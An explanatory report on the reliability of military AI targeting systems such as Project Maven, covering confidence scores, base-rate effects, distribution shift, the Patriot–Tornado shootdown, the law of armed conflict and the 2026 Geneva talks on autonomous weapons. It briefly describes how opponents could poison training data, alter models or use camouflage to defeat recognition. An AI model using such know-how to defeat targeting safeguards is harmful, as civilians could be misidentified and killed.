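# Reliability of military AI under attack and under the law of armed conflict

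## Military AI systems and the two reasons they must be reliable

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in camera and radar data, to advise commanders on what to strike, and to guide weapons that pick out targets on their own. Most of this software rests on machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to thousands of labelled examples, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like, and then run it on new data. These models do well on data that resemble the examples but can fail badly on other data. That weakness matters in war for two reasons. First, an army that relies on a faulty system wastes weapons and loses soldiers, and its opponent has a strong incentive to look for the conditions in which the system fails. Second, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, forbids attacks that the attacker cannot direct at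 a lawful target.

### Three kinds of system

It helps to sort these systems by what goes in, what comes out and who acts on the result.

A target recognition system takes in sensor data, such as drone video or satellite photographs, and outputs a list of objects, each with a class ("truck", "tank") and a position. Usually an analyst reads the list, but it can also go straight into another program. The best-known example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for the US Congress, describes how Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Newer projects put recognition on the vehicle itself. The US Army plans to fit its future XM30 infantry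 fighting vehicle with sensors that search for and track enemy drones, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a summary of the audit by the news agency Report.

A decision-support system combines such detections with much other data and proposes targets or courses of action to a person, who decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. ("Maven" covers the whole programme, including the recognition models, while the Smart System is the platform on which users see and act on the results.) The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a recognition model draws a yellow box around an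 object in live video. The user selects the box, compares the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, lets users ask the system questions in ordinary English.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, uses data from its own sensors to select and engage targets without further human action. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the United States has given the United Nations much the same definition, and that critics say it would cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, meets the definition with simple tracking functions. Russia's Lancet,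 a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly uses AI to choose that target. Some munitions can switch between a mode in which a person authorises each attack and one in which the software attacks on its own. This is part of why no one can agree on what the term means, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The same recognition model can be used in all of these systems, but the time available to catch its errors before a strike differs. An analyst may have an afternoon to recheck a list of detections, a commander may have minutes to review a ranked list of possible strikes, and nobody rechecks an autonomous weapon's detections before it fires.

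The United States has used such tools on a large scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours and more than 13,000 in thirty-eight days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the use of "advanced AI tools" without naming any and said that humans make the final decisions. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK among the other states that have brought AI into targeting, and finds that the scale and pace of its use over Iran were new.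 The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), and the Pentagon has yet to publish its findings on a strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The strike counts don't show what share of targets the system identified correctly, and neither does an exercise described by CSIS, in which some 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

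### From an image to a class and a score

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, with one or more numbers for the brightness of each point. A recognition model, today usually a neural network, turns this grid into one number for each class it can recognize, through a long chain of multiplications and additions containing millions of adjustable values. In training, engineers run labelled pictures through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the error between the output and the label. The engineers don't specify which features the model should use. It may learn to tell tanks from buses by their tracks and turrets, or by the mud they stand on if all the tanks in the training pictures happened to be on mud.

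Suppose the list holds tank, truck and bus, and for a new picture the network puts out the raw values 5, 2 and 1. A common last step, the softmax function, converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of class *i* = e^(*z_i*) / (e^(*z_1*) + e^(*z_2*) + … + e^(*z_n*))

where *z_i* is the raw value for class *i* and *n* is the number of classes. Here the scores come to about 0.94 for tank, 0.05 for truck and 0.02 for bus. The software reports "tank, 0.94", provided that 0.94 lies above a threshold that someone has set beforehand.

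It is unsafe to read this score as a 94 per cent chance that the object is a tank, because the formula uses only the differences between the raw values. Raw values of −1, −4 and −5 give the same 0.94. A combine harvester belongs to none of the three classes, but this version of the model cannot return "none of these". If the harvester matches all three classes poorly, and tank a little less poorly than the others, the model will label it a tank with a high score.

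Training also tends to make scores too high, because it pushes the score of the right label towards 1. Engineers can check for this by collecting all the detections with a score near 0.9 and counting how many are correct. If about nine in ten are, the scores are "calibrated". But this result holds only for data like those used in the check. If the check used as many pictures of tanks as of buses, and the road under the drone carries a thousand buses for every tank, then "tank" detections with a score of 0.9 will be wrong far more often than one time in ten.

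Correctly identifying an object is not enough to establish that it can lawfully be attacked. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On either account, the software was right that there was a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it or whether they were lawful targets.

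### Reliability, robustness and security

A military AI system's operating envelope is the set of places, times, targets, sensors and circumstances for which tests have shown how it performs. For example, if the makers of a drone camera for finding armoured vehicles have tested it in summer, by day, over farmland, from below 1,500 metres and against six types of vehicle, those conditions are its operating envelope.

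Reliability is how consistently the camera does its task under the conditions it was designed for. If it finds nine out of ten vehicles on one clear July morning, it should find about nine out of ten on the next.

Robustness is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions change. The change may happen by chance, as with snow or dust, or an opponent may cause it, as when a tank crew covers the turret with a net and branches. Neural networks have a poor record of robustness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe "brittleness", an often rapid drop in performance outside the training data, which can follow from variations that a person would think irrelevant. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in the desert. Testing too narrowly can also hide failures. If developers train a system on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe, tuning it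 to do well there can make it worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. Systems trained on varied data therefore still need to be tested in varied conditions, and their operating envelope should be based on those tests.

Security is how well the system's data, model, software and radio links withstand interference. An opponent might slip mislabelled pictures into the training set, alter the model file, or replace the video on its way to the operator. These attacks change the system or what reaches it, whereas the net over the turret changes only the scene. A perfectly secure camera can therefore still miss a tank under a net, and being able to see through every net doesn't help if someone has swapped the model. The distinction isn't always clear, since an opponent who steals a copy of the model can use it to work out which camouflage will defeat it.

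In their foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers warn that training data may not match the situation on the ground and that malicious actors may exploit weaknesses in the algorithm. Good results on a test range are evidence of reliability, but they are much weaker evidence that a system will work in conditions it was not tested in, such as snow, and almost no evidence that it will withstand sabotage.

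### Where the two reasons part

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the three duties in the law of armed conflict that bear most directly on targeting. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require the parties to do everything feasible to verify targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

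These duties fall on people. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, stress that commanders remain responsible whatever technology they use and however autonomous it is. A commander who can't predict what a system will do will struggle to meet these duties. Gary Corn, a former lawyer on the staff of the highest-ranking US military officer, told Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the user needs a level of confidence that the system will stay within what the law allows.

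Military interest and legal duty often require the same thing. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University says that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). This is a sound argument for funding tests, because the same tests serve both purposes, but it oversimplifies the errors that AI systems make.

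If a drone camera misses a tank, the army suffers a military loss, possibly a grave one, but breaks no law, since nothing obliges it to find every tank. If the camera mistakes a bus for a tank and a missile follows, the army has wasted the missile, left the real tank in the field and killed civilians. Whether it has also broken the law depends on what the attackers knew and what they could feasibly have checked. In Corn's account, an investigator would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it. Firing at a plywood decoy in an empty field wastes a missile but raises no legal question. An attack on a real tank beside a full apartment block may be disproportionate even if the system identifies the tank correctly. Assaad and Dorsey observe that developers rarely build safeguards for judgements of proportionality into these systems,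 and doubt that they could.

Missed detections can also matter legally. When software counts the people near a target, missing a person makes the expected civilian harm look smaller than it is.

The two reasons for reliability conflict most over where to set the threshold. Suppose the drone passes over 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. With the threshold at 0.5, it reports 95 of the tanks and mistakes 50 of the civilian vehicles for tanks. At 0.9, those figures fall to 80 and 5. The figures are invented, but raising a threshold can only remove reports, both correct and mistaken. A commander facing a tank attack has reason to prefer the lower setting. The duty to verify targets is a reason to use the higher one or to check each report further, which takes time. Only a better model or better sensor data can increase the number of tanks reported while reducing the number of civilian vehicles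 mistaken for them.

An opponent can profit from either error. A tank that the camera misses survives to fire. When the camera reports a bus as a tank, the attacker wastes a missile and, if the missile hits, loses some of its standing. Assaad and Dorsey warn that unlawful harm erodes the legitimacy of a whole operation, and O'Connor reports that Iran's ambassador told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that the United States and Israel had made AI an instrument of aggression. An opponent can also cause both errors by hiding its tanks under nets. If it hides enough of them, the other side will be tempted to lower the detection threshold to find them, and the system will then report more buses as tanks.

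## What the law of armed conflict demands of a system's performance

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum score for a target recognition system. Its rules concern attacks, and how well a system must perform has to be worked out from them. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. If a camera reports a bus as a tank, the error is therefore not itself an attack, but it matters in law because of what people do with the report.

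### The articles and what they require

Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction, and Article 52 defines which objects are military objectives. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, which is recognizable in a camera image. A school that a brigade has made its headquarters contributes by its use, which may not show in a picture of the roof. Someone has to establish that use from other intelligence, however good the recognition model is.

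If there is doubt about whether a house, a school or another normally civilian object is contributing to military action, Article 52 also requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people. A model that always returns the nearest class and cannot report "unsure" hides the doubt that should trigger these presumptions. Identifying human targets poses a further difficulty, because the law protects a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and that soldier still wears the same uniform.

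Article 51(4) comes closest to a performance standard for weapons. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective" and attacks with a weapon whose effects the user cannot limit as the Protocol requires. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether the Orkan, an unguided rocket, was such a weapon. Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, had ordered his forces to fire Orkans at Zagreb in May 1995. The judges assessed the weapon together with how he used it, and held that its wide scatter and the range from which his forces fired it made it incapable of hitting a specific target.

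The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) uses the words "expected" and "anticipated", so the judgement depends on what the attacker could foresee, and a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach. Software can supply some of the quantities, such as the number of people near a target or the radius of a blast. A commander who uses those figures needs to know whether they tend to be too high or too low. If tests show that a drone camera misses a third of the people under trees, the commander should expect about nine people when it counts six in an orchard. The commander has to judge how those nine lives weigh against the military advantage, since the two have no common unit.

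Article 57, on precautions, places the most detailed duties on the user. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and take the same care in choosing weapons and methods. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared on joining the Protocol that "feasible" means what is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations.

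These duties mean that the user of a decision-support system needs something to check a proposed target against, such as the image, its date and a second source. Verification is harder with an autonomous weapon. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know precisely what it will strike, or when or where. That person must therefore verify beforehand, by choosing an area and a period in which the weapon is unlikely to encounter anything civilian that it could mistake for a target. If the weapon has no radio link, nobody can call it back if a civilian bus enters the area.

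The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. They are still bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. A large study of state practice, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2005, concluded that distinction, the ban on indiscriminate attacks, proportionality and precautions are all customary law. The United States criticised the study's methods but accepts these principles.

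States disagree more about the details. The United States long denied that customary law includes the presumption of civilian status in doubtful cases, though the Pentagon added a version of it to its law of war manual in 2023. Turkey, which has not joined the Protocol either, accepted a UN text on autonomous weapons in September 2026 but recorded a reservation. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that passages containing the word "must" applied to each state only as far as its existing obligations went, and that Turkey did not acknowledge them as settled custom. A non-party can thus agree that it must distinguish soldiers from civilians and still deny that custom requires any particular way of testing or reviewing software that helps it do so.

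### Why the law sets no error rate

An error rate describes many cases, but what an attacker knew and could feasibly have checked differs from one attack to the next. Error rates can also measure different things, such as the share of civilian vehicles reported as tanks, the share of reports that turn out to be wrong, or the number of civilians killed per strike. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

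In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because of the shelling of the town of Knin in 1995. The trial judges treated shells that had landed more than 200 metres from any military objective as evidence that his artillery had not aimed at one. The appeals judges rejected the 200-metre standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it, and a majority overturned the convictions. The case concerned artillery, but a court that wanted to hold a recognition system to a standard of, say, 95 per cent would also have to explain its figure.

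Three readings of the law offer a standard other than a number. Under one, the standard is what a reasonable commander would accept. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the same tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. For software, the question is whether such a person, knowing the test results and the conditions of the day, would have relied on the output. This fits how courts already work, but it gives little guidance while a technology is new and practice is unsettled. The standard can also fall over time, because if every army gets used to a poor system, relying on it begins to look reasonable.

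Human performance at the same task would be easier to measure. On this reading, a system is good enough if it identifies targets at least as well as the soldier or analyst it replaces. The standard then depends on which human is chosen, since a tired gunner with a thermal sight sets a much lower bar than a rested analyst with two video feeds. Even if a system matches human performance on average, its risks can differ, because a hundred drones with the same model may all mistake the same type of bus for a tank at the same time, whereas a hundred gunners make different mistakes. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in the military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, rejects the direct comparison of machine with human for another reason: people deploy and maintain every autonomous weapon, so the fair comparison is between people who use it and people who use conventional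 weapons.

The reading that requires the best feasible means is based on Article 57. If a commander could practicably use a more discriminating sensor or weapon, or send the drone back for a second look, the less careful method is unlawful even if its error rate would otherwise be tolerable. The standard therefore rises with what an army has, so a rich army must meet a higher one than a poor army. Few states accept that Article 57 obliges them to buy the best equipment on the market. This reading could even require commanders to use AI where it demonstrably makes fewer mistakes.

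The human comparison has the least support in the Protocol's text. No article permits an attack because a person would have made the same mistake, though human results are useful evidence of what is achievable. The other two readings are compatible. Article 57 requires the attacker to take feasible precautions, and a court later judges whether the attacker took enough of them by the standard of a reasonable commander. Neither reading makes it lawful to use a weapon that fails Article 51(4). If nobody can direct the weapon at a specific target in the planned conditions, using it is unlawful even if the army has nothing better.

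### Whether current systems are too unreliable to be lawful

Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow doubt that autonomous weapons can reliably tell combatants from civilians, or from combatants who are surrendering. In legal terms, their argument relies on Article 51(4). To direct a weapon at a target, the user must be able to predict roughly what it will hit. If a recognition model misidentifies objects in ways that nobody can foresee, the user can't make that prediction, and the weapon is indiscriminate. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the US broadcaster NPR that current systems do not understand context as people do and that "the risks are incredibly high" that they will misidentify a target, according to International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

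Developers of conventional weapons have long followed a strict sequence of specifying, testing and verifying, because a failure can kill. Assaad and Dorsey also write that developers and buyers of military AI have often sidelined that sequence or deliberately cut it short for speed. They conclude that the resulting systems are technically inadequate and may in some cases be unlawful. Their evidence for the harm comes from reports on Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza, though their paper gives no error rates for these systems. They concede that two of them, Lavender and Gospel, could in principle pass a formal legal review. They think the problem lies more in how the army used them, above all in the volume of targets the systems produced.

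*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the conditions and the user, so no single number can describe it. Even a rifle jams more in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less if the marine using it clears the sand from the breech. An anti-radiation missile flies towards the strongest radio source in its search area and generally cannot tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If someone fires it into an area that contains both and it destroys the civilian one, the article blames the user, who should have predicted that result. But the article argues that one could lawfully send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench within a small area and a short time, since an army may shell such a trench without making further judgements about each shell.

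This reply defeats the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, and the Orkan judgment, in which the range of fire mattered, supports it. But it is a weaker defence of any particular system that an army wants to use now. If reliability holds only for one task, place and user, the army needs evidence for that combination, which Assaad and Dorsey say is often missing. The comparison with the rifle is also somewhat weak, because a soldier can see the sand and knows what it does to a breech, while a drone operator can't see that the model learned to recognise tanks by the mud around them, and may find out only when it fails in a dry summer. The article answers that opaque things can still be reliable, as trained assault dogs are. But handlers know from long experience when a dog is likely to misbehave, and users of a new model have no such experience.

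### How a good detector produces a bad list

A worked example shows why the place of use matters so much. Suppose a drone watches the roads of a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. Its recognition system finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning that it reports 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles as military. It therefore reports 95 of the 100 military vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Of its 194 alerts, 95 are correct, or 49 per cent. The general formula is

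military share of alerts = *d* × *M* / (*d* × *M* + *f* × *C*)

where *M* and *C* are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles, *d* is the share of military vehicles that the system detects and *f* is the false alarm rate. The civilian vehicles are so numerous that even a small *f* produces a long list of mistakes.

| Case | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Military share of alerts |
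|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| Camouflage cuts detection to 40%, 1% false alarms | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| 95% detection, 1% false alarms, but half of the 10,000 vehicles are military | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

A seller could truthfully advertise the system in the top row as 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. With the camouflage it is still 98 per cent accurate. Almost all of those correct classifications are civilian vehicles that the system rightly ignored, so the accuracy figure is of very little help to a commander deciding whether to believe an alert.

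A list of alerts breaks no law even if half the vehicles on it are civilian, because an alert is not an attack. The list may be a good starting point for an analyst, since it narrows 10,000 vehicles to 194. If the analyst rejects nine in ten of the civilian vehicles on it and keeps all the military ones, 95 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones remain, the same result as from the system with a tenth of the false alarms. The analyst may do worse if the only evidence is the blurred picture that misled the model. It is hard to imagine a reasonable commander firing at all 194 vehicles without a check when one was feasible, since each is slightly more likely to be civilian than military. In the last row of the table, the same software produces a list that is 99 per cent military. The commander would still have to take feasible precautions, but could place far more weight on an alert.

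The row with camouflage shows what an opponent can do without touching the software. The system wrongly reports 99 civilian vehicles with or without the nets, but the civilian share of the alerts rises from 51 to 71 per cent because there are fewer correct alerts. If the analyst works as well as before, about 10 civilian vehicles will be left beside 40 military ones, or one in five instead of one in eleven. A force that still wants to destroy as many tanks as it did last week will feel pressure to check its alerts less carefully. Camouflage is lawful, and the attacker owes civilians the same care whether or not the enemy uses it. Once the nets are up, a commander can no longer rely on last week's figure of 49 per cent for the share of alerts that are correct.

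### The dispute over new rules

For more than a decade, states have met in Geneva to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

In 2019, states meeting in Geneva endorsed eleven guiding principles. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares these with the principles that the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO have adopted for military AI. All three of those lists include reliability. In the Geneva principles, states affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies in full and called for risk assessments and measures to reduce risk, but they did not include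 a principle of reliability. None of these lists is legally binding.

The parties then asked a group of government experts to write the elements of a possible instrument. The group met for thirty days over three years and reached consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the next day that the text was not yet public. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text to the parties the following week. An automatic transcript of his speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

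By his account, the text defines lethal autonomous weapon systems, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and lists measures to reduce risk at various stages of a system's life. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand how the system will be used and what effects to expect from it in different circumstances. The definition depends on what a weapon can do. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On the last day of the talks, the chair stated for the record that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. A munition that can switch into an autonomous mode therefore seems to fall under the definition even if its maker meant it mainly for remote control.

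The text is weaker on performance. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version drops all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. France praised the outcome but told the other parties that the text lacked the technical characteristics of tests, reviews of modified systems, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

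The effect of the deletions is debatable. Much of the idea of predictability survives, because a requirement to understand a weapon's expected effects is hard to meet if nobody can predict what the weapon will do. In the debate on the draft, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had argued that understanding a system's effects depends on predictability and reliability, and had warned against relying on tests in "realistic simulations". Without the deleted terms, a state can more easily claim that it understands its weapon while publishing nothing about how often the weapon errs. But existing law has not changed, and Article 57 still requires a party to the Protocol to verify its targets.

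The parties took up the text at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Russia delayed the opening by refusing to adopt the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end. Early on 21 November, the parties gave the experts two more years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, A News reported. The mandate is to "develop" the instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

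The ICRC wants a treaty and regrets that the conference did not immediately order negotiations on one. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict, and that its spokespeople contrast such weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. These two proposals would make the performance problem easier, because a machine would no longer have to determine whether a man with raised hands is surrendering or whether a school has become a headquarters. It would only have to recognise objects such as tanks and warships, though it could still mistake a bus for a tank.

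Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle any of the questions the experts had left open. Estimates of support for negotiations vary with what people count. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour in September. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that puts the figure at nearly 100 in November. The ICRC cites a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

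Accounts conflict on what France and Germany wanted. International Business Times UK, citing NPR, lists them among the states that demanded a timetable for binding rules, while RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, says they preferred a non-binding agreement. France itself said in September that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards whatever mandate all could accept.

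Russia holds that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, and says it has seen no convincing argument for further bans or limits. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how its people control them. The claim about harm would weaken the case for a ban if true, but the delegate offered no test results to support it.

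The United States also opposes binding rules. It favours non-binding guidelines, and its plan would allow five years to draft them. It showed more interest than Russia in the substance. Its delegate praised the agreed passages on human judgement and called for subgroups on legal and technical questions, voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law, and more work on when a state should review a system again after modifying it. The delegates who spoke to the *Guardian* said that in November the Americans were seeking consensus while the Russians were stalling.

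## How military systems fail without an attacker

Military software has often failed without enemy interference. The documented cases have five main causes. A system may meet conditions unlike its training data, give a high score to a wrong answer, apply a rule that its programmers wrote too broadly, or work from wrong or outdated data. Its crew may also be unable to correct it. Real accidents often combine several of these causes, but separating them is useful because each needs a different repair and gives an opponent a different weakness to exploit. New training images will not correct an old target list, for example. Troops who survive because an enemy system failed have learned something about when it fails, and can try to recreate those conditions.

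### Conditions unlike the training data

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was trained on. Project Maven has repeatedly encountered this problem. At the end of 2017, its team sent the first recognition models to Somalia to find objects in drone video, but the special operators there thought them useless and disconnected them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts this from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The models later became more helpful. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

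Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at that time were wrong. That figure alone doesn't prove that the models were poor, since even a good detector produces mostly false alarms where there is little to find. Finding one hidden person doesn't prove that the software was better than the screeners, either. A fair comparison would give both the same footage and count each one's misses and false alarms.

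*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. "Success rate" could mean the share of people found or the share of detections that were correct, so the size of the fall is more informative than either figure. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so preparing one for a new country or season is slow.

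These figures are old, and the models have changed since. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but the gains it reports are in speed and staffing. For instance, it cites an unnamed official who says language models have made targeting five times faster. If a system produces five times as many target proposals at the same error rate, people have five times as many wrong ones to catch.

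Distribution shift can cause a run of false alarms over one kind of terrain. It can also go unnoticed, because a missed tank produces no alert and the crew discovers the problem only when another source reports the tank. The opponent may notice sooner. If its vehicles survive more often on snow than on bare ground, it can park more of them on snow without knowing anything about the software.

### High scores on wrong answers

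A drop in accuracy is more dangerous when a system's confidence scores stay high. This happened in a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition system, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. The system had done well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Simpson as saying that the system was now right about 25 per cent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

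If the average score was about 0.9, a user who trusted the scores would expect about 90 correct answers in every 100 but get 25. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might remove few errors, because so many wrong answers had high scores. Simpson blamed the training data.

The only evidence is one general's remarks, and neither the number of images nor the definition of a correct answer has been published. Air Force Times later wrote that the system had achieved 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original report described only a test with a second sensor. The figures can't be used to estimate the accuracy of any system in service today. They show how much scores and accuracy can differ after a change of viewing angle that an analyst might consider minor.

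Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cites, traces such failures to training sets with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. The obvious remedy is to collect images from more angles, which is harder for armies than for carmakers. A carmaker can send out a car to film more pedestrians, but few people can photograph a Chinese or Russian missile launcher from every side. Developers therefore generate artificial images from the real ones they have. These can fill in missing angles, but a model may also learn features that exist only in the artificial images.

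On the operator's screen, a wrong answer with a confidence score of 0.9 looks the same as a right one, so the operator needs an independent idea of what the answer should be. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that this is still possible if the service restricts AI to narrow tasks, where people have a good intuition of what results should look like. An opponent can learn about a system's misplaced confidence from where the weapons land. If several missiles hit the same kind of farm machine, the opponent has reason to leave more of those machines in the open as decoys.

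### A rule that fitted a friendly aircraft

Some of the best-documented failures involve no machine learning. The Patriot, an American air defence system in service since 1984, classifies objects on its radar with rules that people programmed. Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

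The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a radio signal and friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery sent an IFF signal, received no answer and fired.

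The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria, like a low detection threshold, catch more unfamiliar missiles but also mistake more aircraft for missiles. There was a reason for broad criteria, since a missed anti-radiation missile could have killed the Patriot's crew.

US Central Command's investigation gave a narrower explanation. It concluded that the failure of the Tornado's IFF equipment caused the misidentification and that the Patriot crew followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two inquiries agree that the Tornado did not answer, but the British one also listed the Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, training and communications among the contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident,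 because radio equipment will sometimes fail and an air defence system has to allow for friendly aircraft that stay silent.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its own review. It found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and called for more operator control. But it judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth.

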